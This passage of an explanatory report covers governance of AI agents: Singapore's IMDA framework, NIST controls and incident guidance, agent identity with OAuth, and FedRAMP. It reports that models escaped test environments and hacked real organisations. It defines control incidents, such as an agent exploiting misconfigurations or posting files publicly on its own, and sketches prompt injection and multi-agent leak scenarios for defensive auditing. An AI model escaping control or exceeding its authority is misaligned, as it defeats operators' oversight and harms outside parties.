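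On the day it launched the kit, IMDA announced the first five testing firms accredited by its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. Each accreditation lasts one year and covers particular kinds of testing. Four of the five firms (AIDX Tech, Knovel, PwC and Resaro) also appear in the framework's acknowledgements so, as with AIUC-1, some of the companies that helped shape the guidance now have a business interest in it. Accreditation applies to the tester. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* warns that accreditation doesn't guarantee the safety of any system tested, and that an assessment doesn't cover later changes to that system.

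### GovTech's phased rollout

IMDA also advises companies to introduce agents gradually, because no test before launch will cover everything. GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, did this with coding agents. It introduced Windsurf and GitHub Copilot's agent mode in October 2025 and Claude Code in April 2026, after testing for manipulation, invented output and compromised tool servers.

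In the first phase, only GovTech's own employees could use the agents, and only on non-critical systems with limited access to data. GovTech also barred connections through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of linking agents to outside tools. Meanwhile, it built central logging and a process for connecting to approved MCP servers, and had testers attack these safeguards. The second phase was just beginning when IMDA published the case. It extends the agents to developers in other agencies and later to outside contractors. The first approved connection is to the design tool Figma.

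GovTech also changed its safeguards after seeing that developers found constant approval requests tiring. It let them run agents in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer where some commands can run without approval. The sandbox limits the damage a bad command can do, so safety depends less on the developer's attention. For frequent, low-risk commands, this is probably a better answer to automation bias than training people to concentrate harder.

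An auditor could check every restriction in the first phase from user lists, network settings and logs. The decision to expand beyond that phase would be harder to check, because the case study gives no condition that GovTech had to meet first. An example of such a condition is "no serious incident in six months", although meeting it would mean little if few people used the agents or the logs missed incidents.

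The same difficulty affects later changes to an agent. IMDA recommends a light review for small changes to the agent's instructions and a full review when it gets a new model or more autonomy. A company would have to judge whether a change is small by how it affects test results, since rewording one sentence can change what an agent does.

### Informing and training users

The framework's last dimension distinguishes people who encounter an agent, such as customers, from employees who work with one. Customers mainly need to know that they are dealing with an agent, what it may do, how it uses their data, and whom to contact when it goes wrong. Employees also need training in how agents typically fail.

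IMDA also warns that agents may take over the simple tasks that new staff learn from. If an agent then fails, staff may no longer know how to do the work by hand. To check whether training has prevented this, a company could switch the agent off for a day and see whether its staff can still run the process, since attendance records would not show that they can.

### What voluntary status means

No one can penalise a company merely for ignoring the framework, but existing law applies to what the company's agents do. In reply to a parliamentary question, MDDI (2025) named the Personal Data Protection Act, the Workplace Fairness Act and the Broadcasting Act among the laws that already cover many AI risks. Once the workplace fairness rules are in force, an employer whose agent screens job applicants unfairly can't escape them by blaming the software or by following the framework.

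It is less clear how much care the law requires. In August 2026 an MP asked what standard of care applies to companies whose agents act without human review of each decision. MDDI (2026) pointed to the framework and did not state a standard. A court or regulator might treat the framework as evidence of what a careful company does, but companies can't count on that, so they bear the legal risk without knowing in advance which precautions would be enough.

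Members of Parliament have also asked when the guidance might become binding. In May, MDDI (2026) did not specify a trigger and said it would keep watching how different sectors use agents. In July, MDDI (2026) gave general criteria: how a company deploys the technology, what harm could follow, and whether existing measures deal with it. The ministry added that guidelines can give regulators useful experience before they make rules.

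### Flexible guidance or comparable results

The case for guidance is that the risks of agents are still "honestly not completely well understood", as Teo said in July (quoted in Young, 2026, *Risks of autonomous AI agents not yet fully understood*). IMDA revised the framework within four months of its launch, and a statute would be difficult to revise that quickly. A premature rule could also require the wrong thing. MDDI's May reply went further than most of the framework's wording by saying that organisations should not allow irreversible actions without human review. IMDA counts sending communications as irreversible, so a rule that applied this literally would require a person to approve every message from a customer service agent. Companies would then either abandon the agent or approve messages without reading them.

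The drawback is that nobody can compare the results. Two banks can both say they follow the framework even if one tests its agent five times and the other five hundred. The case studies don't make comparison possible either, because the companies mostly describe their own safeguards and seldom report how often these failed. When an MP asked in February how the ministry would audit AI models against its governance framework, MDDI (2026) replied that testing standards were still developing.

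The argument for flexibility is strongest where companies are still learning which safeguards work, as GovTech was with its approvals. It is weaker for measures that vary little from one use to another, such as keeping a register of agents or preserving records of failures. Singapore could make those measures compulsory without deciding how many approvals a coding agent needs.

Finance may get more precise checks sooner. In July 2026, the Monetary Authority of Singapore and industry partners proposed checkpoints that verify and record an agent's action before it takes effect, according to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026). An auditor can check each payment because it is either within the agent's mandate and risk limits or outside them. The results would still be hard to compare between banks if each set its own limits.

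The government may also go beyond guidance. Teo has suggested that AI may eventually need a safety regime like civil aviation's (Lee, 2026, *AI may need aviation-style safety regulations to gain trust*). In October, she said that Singapore was studying stronger safeguards for high-risk uses (CNA, 2026, *Singapore studying stronger safeguards for high-risk AI uses*). Singapore also plans to promote common testing tools for agents when it chairs the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN in 2027 (AsiaOne, 2026, *Who answers for AI agents?*). Common tools would make results easier to compare, even under a voluntary framework, if companies ran the same tests and published the results.

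## NIST: voluntary frameworks and security controls for agents

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Department of Commerce, writes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. Its AI guidance, like Singapore's, is voluntary, so NIST cannot fine a firm for ignoring it or order a vendor to withdraw an agent. But US laws, procurement rules and contracts refer to NIST documents so often that many organisations in practice have to follow some of them.

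### How voluntary documents become binding

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act makes certain NIST standards compulsory for federal agencies. FIPS 199 requires an agency to rate how much harm a failure of each system could do. FIPS 200 then requires it to protect each system with controls from a NIST catalogue called Special Publication (SP) 800-53. A private company with no government work does not have to use the catalogue.

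Contracts extend the obligation to suppliers. Defence contractors that hold certain sensitive but unclassified information must meet SP 800-171, which NIST derived largely from SP 800-53. FedRAMP uses SP 800-53 to assess cloud services. Legislatures can also reward compliance without requiring it. Texas's 2025 AI law offered a defence to companies that discover their own violation through an internal review and substantially comply with NIST's generative AI risk profile or a comparable framework.

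In each case someone other than NIST decides who must comply and what happens to those who don't. A vendor that says it "follows NIST" may therefore have a legal duty to comply and an outside assessor, or it may be describing a voluntary choice that no one outside the company has checked.

### The AI Risk Management Framework

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), published in January 2023, divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. Govern covers policies, roles and accountability. Map covers identifying what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure covers testing and tracking those risks, and Manage covers deciding what to do about them, including whether to use the system at all.

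The firm with the document agent could apply all four functions. It might make one partner responsible for the agent, note that the other side in a dispute writes some of what the agent reads, test the agent with planted instructions, and then restrict its email tool. Another firm could apply the same functions and reach a different result, because NIST lets each organisation decide how much risk is acceptable.

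One outcome under Manage is that the organisation should have mechanisms, and people responsible for them, to deactivate a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. NIST doesn't specify how quickly this must work or whether it includes cancelling an agent's credentials. A firm that can stop its agent in five seconds and one that has to phone the vendor during office hours could both say they have such a mechanism.

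A company that says it is "aligned with NIST" has therefore not necessarily been certified. The AI RMF has no pass mark, and NIST neither accredits auditors for it nor certifies companies against it. NIST says that organisations can borrow "as many – or as few – suggestions as apply" to them from the framework's playbook and its planned AI security overlays, so a company that has adopted three suggestions can truthfully claim alignment.

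NIST does validate some products, such as encryption modules. Accredited laboratories test them against the FIPS 140-3 standard, and buyers can look up the resulting certificate by number. A claim that an agent is "NIST-aligned" comes with no such certificate, so the buyer needs to ask which document and version the vendor used, which parts it applied, and who checked.

### SP 800-53 and the overlay project

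SP 800-53 is much closer to an audit standard. Its controls and enhancements (additions that make a control stricter or more specific) number about a thousand and cover access, logging, incident response and other areas. A companion, SP 800-53B, groups them into baselines for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems. Another, SP 800-53A, gives assessors procedures for checking each control by examining documents, interviewing staff and running tests.

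Many controls contain blanks, which NIST calls organization-defined parameters. For example, an organisation must review access rights at a frequency it chooses. One company could write "monthly" and another "every three years", and both could pass, so a buyer needs to see the chosen values as well as the result.

The catalogue applies to any information system, including an agent, but NIST wrote most of it with conventional software in mind. A control overlay adapts it to one kind of system by selecting controls, changing their wording, filling in blanks or adding guidance. In August 2025 NIST proposed a series of overlays for AI, called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS). NIST says the overlays are voluntary, but an agency or customer could still require them by contract.

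The project has since changed its name to COSIS. An executive order of 29 September 2026 told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order uses the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems, and that nobody has to rewrite older documents. In federal documents, "SI" can therefore refer to ordinary software, such as a program that ranks job applications.

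The series is well behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft overlay in early fiscal 2026, which began in October 2025. In an annotated outline from January 2026, NIST (2026) moved the target to the third fiscal quarter, which ended in June, and planned to finish the whole series in 2027 if resources allowed. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still offered only the outline on 20 October.

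| Planned report | Subject | Status on 20 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| IR 8605 | Overview and method | Partly outlined; no public draft listed |
| IR 8605A | Using and fine-tuning predictive AI | Outline with sample controls; no public draft listed |
| IR 8605B | Adapting and using generative AI | Proposed use case |
| IR 8605C | Controls for AI developers | Proposed use case |
| IR 8605D | Using single agents and multi-agent systems | Two proposed use cases |

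The agent volume comes last in the planned order. This is unfortunate for buyers, because existing controls need the most interpretation when applied to agents, but it lets NIST try out its method on simpler systems first.

NIST's related Cyber AI Profile applies its general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. NIST released a preliminary draft in December 2025 and held the profile's second workshop on 14 January 2026. The profile can help a company set priorities, while the overlays would give more detail on individual controls.

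The overlays are meant to supplement an existing security programme. In its outline, NIST assumes that the organisation already has the moderate baseline in place, although it invited comments on that assumption. An overlay may therefore include an enhancement without the basic control it builds on. An auditor who checked only the overlay could overlook a basic failing, such as a lack of backups.

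### Least privilege applied to an agent

Least privilege means giving people and programs only the access they need. It is control AC-6 in SP 800-53, and NIST also used it as a sample in the January outline. That outline concerns predictive AI, such as a model that forecasts when a machine will fail, but its AC-6 text mentions AI agents. The table paraphrases NIST's text and, in the right-hand column, illustrates how the firm might apply it to the document agent.

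| NIST's text, paraphrased | Where it appears | Illustration for the document agent |
|---|---|---|
| Users, and processes acting for them, get only the access needed for assigned tasks | SP 800-53, AC-6 | The agent can read one matter folder and email one outside lawyer |
| The organisation reviews privileges at a frequency it chooses | SP 800-53, enhancement AC-6(7) | Each month, the firm checks whether the agent still needs its tools |
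| Chosen software cannot run with more privileges than the person using it | SP 800-53, enhancement AC-6(8), outside the moderate baseline | When Alvarez loses access to the folder, the agent can no longer open it for Alvarez |
| Least privilege also applies to non-human identities, including AI agents | January 2026 outline | The firm includes the agent in its access reviews |
| Permissions should be expected to change over the system's life | January 2026 outline | The firm withdraws access to the folder when the matter closes |

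An assessor could check the first row by examining the agent's permissions, asking the administrator why each is necessary, and trying to send a message to a different address through the agent's email tool. If the message goes out, the control has failed, even if the agent has never misused the tool.

The access an agent needs is harder to judge when its job is less predictable. A customer service agent may have to open any customer's record, because nobody knows who will write in next. The company could give it access to the whole database, or a tool that opens one customer's record after that customer has logged in. An administrator could defend either as the minimum for the job, but an injected instruction could expose far more data if the agent has access to the whole database. An overlay for agents could rule out the broader option by requiring access to be limited to the current request.

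The January outline contains sample text for eleven controls. NIST changed the "discussion" in all of them, which explains a control but does not add to what it requires, and left the requirements unchanged. The AC-6 discussion would help an assessor interpret the control, but it would not add a rule that an agent could fail. NIST's template does allow changes to requirements, so the agent volume could be stricter.

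NIST filled in a blank for only one of the eleven controls, the one on vulnerability scanning. It recommends scanning at deployment, after significant changes to the model or data pipeline, and at intervals that each organisation still has to set. Tying scans to changes in the AI system is valuable, but NIST doesn't define "significant".

Some of the sample text would work poorly for agents. In a control on detecting unauthorised commands, NIST recommends screening input for system-level commands, much as software identifies SQL injection. This may work for a predictive model that expects numbers from a sensor. But a prompt injection in a document can be an ordinary English sentence, so NIST would need to write different text for the agent volume.

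An assessor of a multi-agent system has to trace what the agents can do in combination, because checking each one separately would miss some risks. Suppose the firm adds a scheduling agent that can email anyone but cannot open case files, and lets it exchange messages with the document agent. Each has only the access its own job requires, but an injected instruction could still make the document agent pass a confidential summary to the scheduling agent, which then emails it to a stranger.

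Even a complete set of overlays would not cover all of an agent's behaviour, because NIST designed them to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. An agent that reads only the right folder and emails only the right lawyer could satisfy AC-6 and still send a summary with the wrong hearing date.

### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

CAISI launched a broader programme for agents on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* gives two reasons for it: companies may hesitate to adopt agents they cannot rely on, and agents may be of limited use if they cannot work with one another or with outside systems.

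The initiative has three parts. NIST will help industry develop agent standards and promote American leadership in international standards bodies. It will support open-source protocols that let agents connect to tools and to each other. It will also research agent security and identity, and its centre has already run experiments on hijacking agents.

Under the first pillar, if the plan works, companies and standards committees will write most of the requirements, and NIST will assist by contributing research, convening meetings and commenting. Companies would thus help write the requirements they will have to meet, as happened with AIUC-1.

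The initiative's first activities were consultations. When it began, CAISI was already collecting comments on agent security, and another part of NIST was doing the same for a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. CAISI also planned listening sessions, starting in April, on what prevents particular industries from adopting AI. Riggs, Hamin and colleagues summarised the responses to the security consultation. None of this work sets a requirement that an agent could fail to meet, although those responses suggest demand for overlays.

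### The October 2026 guidance on agent incidents

NIST moved faster on incident response, under pressure from real incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) advises organisations on what to do when an agent exceeds its authority. NIST's centre wrote it with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that it followed a summer in which several leading AI companies said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations. One such incident, in July, involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

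The agencies wrote mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but they say the practices may also apply to deployers. The practices are voluntary, though in its press release NSA (2026) strongly encourages all organisations that use AI to adopt them.

| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls; 2. Prepare the organisation and its staff to respond |
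| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected activity; 4. Check and protect the monitoring itself |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study evidence; 6. Limit the damage and stop the agent |
| Recover | 7. Confirm that containment works, and improve it, before restarting |
| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties; 9. Tell the government; 10. Publish information about the incident |

The first practice includes several measures that an auditor could test. An agent should reach the network only through a monitored gateway, with a strict list of permitted destinations where possible. The operator should be able to block or terminate the agent quickly, and should have a policy for responding to defined scenarios, with software to enforce it. The agencies also advise designing controls on the assumption that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations. For example, a capable agent looking for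 a way to finish its task might discover that a test server can reach the internet, which an ordinary employee might never notice.

### What counts as an incident

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. "Uninstructed" means neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action, so the agencies do not treat an action caused by prompt injection as the primary cause of a control incident. The harm need not reach anyone outside the organisation. A near-miss falls short of a control incident but carries a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

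If hidden text in the other side's document makes the document agent email the case file to a stranger, an attacker has instructed the agent, and the firm has an ordinary security incident. If the lawyer's mailbox rejects an attachment and the agent decides by itself to put the file on a public sharing site, the firm has a control incident. The client's loss could be identical in both cases. To tell them apart, the firm would need a record of what the agent read as well as what it did.

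The distinction helps identify the right fix, since the first case calls for better protection against attackers and the second for a closer look at the agent. But it complicates counting incidents, because NSA describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions with real-world impact outside the user's intent. The hidden-text case would count under that description, while an escape that the operator stopped before it had any effect might not. Two companies using different descriptions could therefore report different totals for the same events.

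### Monitoring, evidence and notification

According to Johnson, the agencies caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluation organisation METR, had told Congress earlier that month that leading companies did almost exactly this, because their agents produce too much data for people to read. A company could have software screen everything and people examine a sample, which should include activity the software did not flag so that reviewers can learn what it misses.

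The agencies also recommend using independent outside auditors and evaluators, and involving executives in decisions to pause or restart a project. Johnson reports that critics think OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, including METR, and ask why the companies don't use established cybersecurity firms. Those firms may be better than the research organisations at reconstructing a break-in, but may know less about what led a model to break in. An auditor of an agent incident would need both kinds of expertise.

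Preserving evidence can conflict with containing the agent. The agencies recommend single-use infrastructure where possible, so that an agent starts each job in a fresh environment and cannot leave itself notes or programs for later. But deleting the environment after the job may also destroy the only record of what happened. The operator can avoid this by continuously copying logs to a system the agent cannot reach. An auditor could test this by running a job, deleting the environment, and asking the operator to reconstruct the agent's actions from the remaining records.

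The guidance is voluntary, so the practices on evidence and notification are not legal duties. A company that does not report an incident to the government breaks no NIST rule, though it may breach a contract or a data breach law. In *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) criticises the guidance for leaving victims exposed.

The agencies' guidance does cover victims in part. It includes a practice on coordinating with affected parties and recommends that operators set up channels for outsiders to report incidents. But the advice is for the organisation running the agent, and a victim may not know which organisation that is. A company whose server an agent has broken into will see only its own side of the intrusion. The operator holds the agent's instructions and logs, and voluntary guidance gives the victim no right to see them. The criticism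 is therefore fair with regard to enforceable rights, although the agencies could not have created such rights in a document of this kind.

NIST is also working on incidents more generally. In *AI Incident Management*, Raunak and Cihon (2026) trace this work to the US government's AI Action Plan, which called for adding AI to existing incident response practice. They presented it at a May 2026 workshop with more than 400 participants. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced the resulting report, IR 8621. Future work includes updating NIST's general incident guide, SP 800-61, improving evidence collection, and clarifying the responsibilities of model developers, deployers and users.

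Responsibilities need clarifying because different organisations often hold different parts of the evidence. In the document agent's case, the model developer may hold records of the model's output, while the law firm holds the email and authorisation logs. If the developer deletes its records after 30 days and the firm discovers the problem after 40, the firm can show which message the agent sent but may be unable to explain why.

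## Agent identity and delegated permission

Incident records are of little use if they show only that someone using Alvarez's account sent an email. An auditor needs to know which agent acted, for whom, and with what authority. Without a record of that authority, nobody can tell whether the agent exceeded its permission or did what Alvarez had asked.

NIST's work on this problem comes from its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from February, consists mostly of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action and how a company can tie that action to a person's approval. The project is limited to agents inside enterprises and leaves agents from untrusted outside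 sources for later. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

In August the team described common bad practices in a NIST blog post, *Back to the Future*. Booth and three colleagues published a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), on 27 October. Blog posts set no requirements, and the NCCoE has not yet issued its planned practice guide. The NCCoE offers a summary of the comments on its project page, *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites more.

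### Shared accounts and long-lived keys

Authentication establishes who or what is making a request, and authorisation determines what the requester may do. Alvarez authenticates with a password and a code from a phone, and the firm's authorisation server then checks whether Alvarez may open the case file. If Alvarez gives the agent that password, the server cannot distinguish the agent from Alvarez.

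In its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains widely used sign-in standards, calls this sharing of credentials the most pressing security threat affecting agents. Members of its working group report that private equity firms' assistants read merger documents through partners' email and SharePoint accounts, and that insurers' agents decide claims while logged in as human adjusters. In both cases, the logs attribute the agents' actions to people. These are anecdotes from unnamed companies, so they don't show how common the practice is, but NIST describes it as a common pattern.

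Shared accounts also weaken the software that looks for stolen passwords, because it relies on each account being used by one person with fairly steady habits. A thousand requests an hour from Alvarez's account could come from a thief or from the agent, and a security team that gets used to such traffic may stop investigating it.

Instead of letting an agent use an employee's password, a company can give it an API key, a long code that a program sends with each request. But anyone who copies the key can use it, and NIST notes that companies often leave keys unprotected in configuration files and logs. Many keys also give access to everything a service offers and work until someone cancels them. If five agents share a key, an auditor can trace an action only to the group.

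Companies can't always avoid keys. In March, the OpenID Foundation wrote that direct access to most model services, including those of OpenAI and Anthropic, still required them. A company can put a gateway between its agents and the model provider so that only the gateway holds the key, but it then has to pay for and maintain the gateway.

Agents on employees' own computers pose a similar problem. An agent that runs under an employee's login can use that employee's files and any browser sessions already open, and its commands look like the employee's. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to show that someone took an action and cannot credibly deny it. NIST suggests confining such agents to a tightly controlled container or surrounding them with software that restricts what they can do.

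### OAuth tokens and workload identity

OAuth is a standard that lets people give a program limited access without giving it their password. The program sends the person to an authorisation server to sign in and approve the access. The server then issues an access token, which the program presents to the service it is accessing. The token specifies what the program may do (its scope), which service should accept it (its audience) and when it expires. The server usually signs the token, so the service can detect any alteration.

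The server also needs to identify the program making the request. A permanent secret stored with the agent would bring back the problem of copied keys. SPIFFE (Secure Production Identity Framework for Everyone) avoids this by giving each workload, or running program, its own cryptographic identity. Software on the machine checks facts about the program, such as which system account runs it, against a register. If they match, the program receives a short-lived certificate for authentication.

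Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. An OAuth extension called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP) ties a token to a private key that the program keeps. The program signs each request with that key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

An agent's identity depends on more than the program it runs. The identity software company SpruceID (2026) recommends tying each agent's identity to particular hardware, software and organisational boundaries. The OpenID Foundation distinguishes the software, the running copy, its instructions and context, the holder of the credential, and the person the agent acts for. Two agents can run the same software on the same model and behave very differently because their instructions differ. The foundation says existing identity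 frameworks cannot represent that difference. Nobody has settled whether an agent should keep its identity after an update.

### Booking a flight through two agents

Suppose Alvarez asks agent A, a general assistant, to book a flight to Denver on 12 May for at most $600. Agent A passes the job to agent B, which reserves a seat and calls a payment tool.

The OAuth token exchange standard, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, provides a way to do this. A gives B its token. B presents that token to the authorisation server, with proof of its own identity, and receives a new token for the next service. The new token's subject is the person the agents act for, and its actor is the agent now using it. The table shows how a firm could set up the tokens.

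| Step | Subject | Actor | Scope | Accepted by | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00: Alvarez asks A to book | Alvarez | A | Reserve and pay for one flight to Denver on 12 May, up to $600 | Agent B | 10:15 |
| 10:04: B reserves a seat | Alvarez | B, after A | Reserve one seat on the chosen flight | The airline's booking system | 10:10 |
| 10:05: B calls the payment tool | Alvarez | B, after A | Pay the airline $480 once | The payment tool | 10:07 |

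An ordinary OAuth scope is often a single word, such as "payments", which would let B pay anyone any amount. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can include details such as the payee and the amount. The payment tool must also record which tokens it has accepted, or B could use the same token twice before 10:07.

An agent's effective permission should be the intersection of what the user, every agent in the chain and the task allow:

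**effective permission = user's permissions ∩ each agent's permissions ∩ task's permissions**

The symbol ∩ means "what these have in common". Suppose Alvarez may spend $2,000 on a trip, A may spend $1,000, B may spend $500, and the task allows $600. The limit is $600 while A acts alone and falls to $500 when B takes over. The $480 fare is therefore allowed, but a $550 fare would not be, even though Alvarez could have bought that ticket without an agent. B also can't book a hotel, which the task doesn't include, or open Alvarez's case files, which B has no permission to read.

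Administrators set the limits for users and agents, but the task's limit may come from a sentence Alvarez typed. If a model turns that sentence into a scope, the model may misread the sentence or follow an instruction injected into a travel website, and request a broader scope than Alvarez intended. Showing Alvarez the destination, date and limit before the server issues the first token would help. This is harder for an open-ended job, and Booth and colleagues ask how to establish least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need to do.

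An agent might also work out something Alvarez should not know by combining several files that Alvarez has permission to read. Intersecting permissions for individual files does not solve this problem. Booth and colleagues ask how a company should determine the sensitivity of such a combined answer.

### Permissions that widen and attribution that disappears

The token exchange standard lets the authorisation server decide the new token's scope, so a badly configured server could give B more authority than A had. B might also ignore Alvarez's token and use its own credential to pay with a company card that has a $10,000 limit. Anyone who could get A to send B a message might then be able to spend $10,000. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who lacks it.

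Attribution can also be lost when a person's request passes through several agents to an outside service, which may see only the last agent. The OpenID Foundation describes this case in its response and says existing token formats do not cleanly represent such a chain. This slightly understates what token exchange can do, because a token can list earlier actors as well as the current one, as in the table. But the standard doesn't require servers to include earlier actors, and services are not supposed to base access decisions on them. The payment tool therefore shouldn't rely on A's name in the token to enforce A's $1,000 limit. The authorisation server has to apply that limit before it issues the token.

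Transaction Tokens, another specification under development, would carry details of the original request through the whole chain. In March the OpenID Foundation said the tokens were not yet widely implemented. A company that needs to preserve the full chain today may have to configure its own servers and tools to do so.

### Revocation

If Alvarez cancels the trip at 10:06, the payment token could still work until 10:07, because a tool that checks only the signature and expiry time would still accept it. The foundation's members have seen a production system whose tokens lasted four months. A thief who copied one on its first day could have used it for most of that time, unless the company had a way to cancel it early.

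The OpenID Foundation recommends that tokens for most agent operations expire within minutes. It also recommends live checks, in which a service queries the authorisation server to confirm that a token is still valid. Live checks detect cancelled tokens sooner but slow down each request, and payments that depend on them stop if the server is unavailable. A company could reasonably use live checks for payments and rely on short expiry times for flight searches.

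An agent whose access token lasts ten minutes may still keep its access for months after the task ends. Many programs that use OAuth also receive a refresh token, which they can exchange for new access tokens without asking the user again. An auditor therefore needs to check the lifetimes of both tokens.

Cancelling A's token may not stop B either. The token exchange standard does not closely tie the new token to the old one, and it leaves implementers to decide whether cancelling the old token also cancels the new one. The firm needs a way to find and cancel every token that came from Alvarez's request. It should also be able to shut off one agent without locking Alvarez out, which is impossible if the two share an account.

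### Approval prompts

Trying to prevent these failures by asking Alvarez to approve every step risks alert fatigue. NIST compares constant requests from agents to attacks in which someone with a stolen password sends login prompts to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve" to make them stop.

The OpenID Foundation recommends setting rules in advance and having the authorisation layer enforce them. Alvarez could approve the destination, date and $600 limit once, and receive another request only if no suitable flight is within that limit. An auditor could then compare the payment with the specific terms Alvarez accepted. NIST mentions a similar idea, in which the user approves a "flight plan" for the agent's actions.

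Prompts can also create a security risk. The Model Context Protocol includes a feature called elicitation that lets an agent request more information during a task. B might use it to ask whether Alvarez prefers an aisle seat, but a malicious tool could use it to request a password. The protocol warns against requesting sensitive information this way, so an auditor should check that the firm's software blocks such requests.

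### What existing protocols leave unsolved

OAuth and SPIFFE can already give each agent its own identity and short-lived, narrow permissions. Many companies don't use them fully, and better standards would not fix the cause. The OpenID Foundation reports that identity teams sometimes get only days to connect an agent, so they reuse existing keys.

Some problems need new standards or rules. OAuth is designed for one person giving access to one program, but an agent in a Slack channel may serve twelve people with different permissions. If the agent uses only the permissions they all share, one contractor with little access can make it nearly useless to the other eleven. If it uses everyone's permissions combined, the contractor may see confidential files. The foundation says current frameworks cannot represent these combinations, so a company has to choose a rule itself.

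When a company receives a token from another company's agent, as an airline might from a law firm's, it must decide whether to trust the server that issued the token. Many companies keep lists of approved servers by hand for this purpose. The OpenID Foundation proposes OpenID Federation, a system of signed records that lets software check these trust relationships automatically. This would scale better than manual lists, but the foundation is recommending its own standard, and it acknowledges in its response that federation does not address prompt injection.

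Websites may also turn away legitimate agents. According to comments to NIST described by the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, bot-detection systems mainly block automation and do not check whether a person has authorised it. If B books through an airline's public website, the site may block B even though Alvarez approved the purchase. Such blocking gives people a reason to let agents impersonate them, which makes actions harder to attribute.

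### Checking a delegation chain

The OpenID Foundation lists seven things that systems should log. The table applies them to the flight payment and, for each one, adds a record that an auditor could compare it with.

| Log field | Entry for the payment | Record to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer of the token | The firm's authorisation server | Servers that the payment tool trusts |
| Agent receiving permission | B | Agent register and B's certificate |
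| Original person or earlier agent | Alvarez, through A | Alvarez's request at 10:00 |
| Scope and audience | Pay the airline $480 once; payment tool only | B's $500 limit and the task's $600 limit |
| Time window | 10:05 to 10:07 | Time of the payment |
| Reduction during the exchange | From booking and paying up to $600, to paying $480 | Scope of A's token |
| Decision by the final service | Allowed | Card statement |

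A shared identifier for the whole booking would let the auditor connect these entries without guessing from their timestamps, which may differ slightly between systems. The firm should also record the version of each agent's instructions, since B's name alone would not show whether someone changed its instructions that morning. The auditor should also check for missing traffic. The OpenID Foundation warns that some monitoring tools miss an agent's messages when the connection switches from ordinary web requests to WebSocket, a protocol for continuous communication.

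Logs of successful bookings won't show whether the tools would have refused an improper one. An auditor could test this with a dummy payment account:

- **Limits:** Have B try to pay $550. The system should refuse because B's limit is $500.
- **Reuse:** Present the payment token twice, then present an unused one to a different tool. The second payment and the other tool should both fail.
- **Theft:** Copy an unused token to another machine without its private key. A system that uses DPoP should reject it.
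- **Delegation:** Have A ask B for something that B can do but Alvarez can't. B should not be able to do it for Alvarez.
- **Departure:** Disable a test employee's account while an agent has a booking scheduled for later. The booking should not go ahead on the old permission.
- **Server failure:** Disconnect the service that checks permissions. Payments that require a live check should stop.

To test revocation, the auditor can cancel A's permission after B has taken over and have B keep trying small payments until one fails. The firm should set the maximum acceptable delay beforehand. If the limit is one minute and B can still pay after three, the control has failed, even if every payment in the firm's real logs was proper.

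## FedRAMP: certifying AI cloud services for US agencies

A vendor that sells a cloud-hosted agent to US government agencies normally has to show some of these access controls to the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. Before FedRAMP began in 2011, each agency vetted cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security requirements differently. FedRAMP reviews a service against common requirements so that every agency can reuse the result.

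Congress put FedRAMP into law in 2022. In July 2024 the White House's Office of Management and Budget replaced the older guidance with a memo that called for more automation and a much larger choice of products, as FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains. The memo, which FedRAMP reproduces, covers cloud products from rented servers to finished software, but not every internet service an agency uses. A vendor-hosted agent that reads an agency's files would normally be in scope. If the agency ran the agent on its own servers, the agent probably would not be in scope, but a hosted model that it called could be.

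### Certification and an agency's own approval

FedRAMP now calls its approval a "certification". It used to call it an "authorization", which people confused with an Authorization to Operate (ATO), an agency's decision to run a system and accept the remaining risk. An agency must still complete the ATO process for any system that uses a certified service, according to FedRAMP's *Agency Use* (2026).

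The two decisions differ because agencies use the same product differently. One agency might have an agent summarise public comments, while another might let it change benefit payments. The certificate is the same in both cases, but the second agency takes on far more risk.

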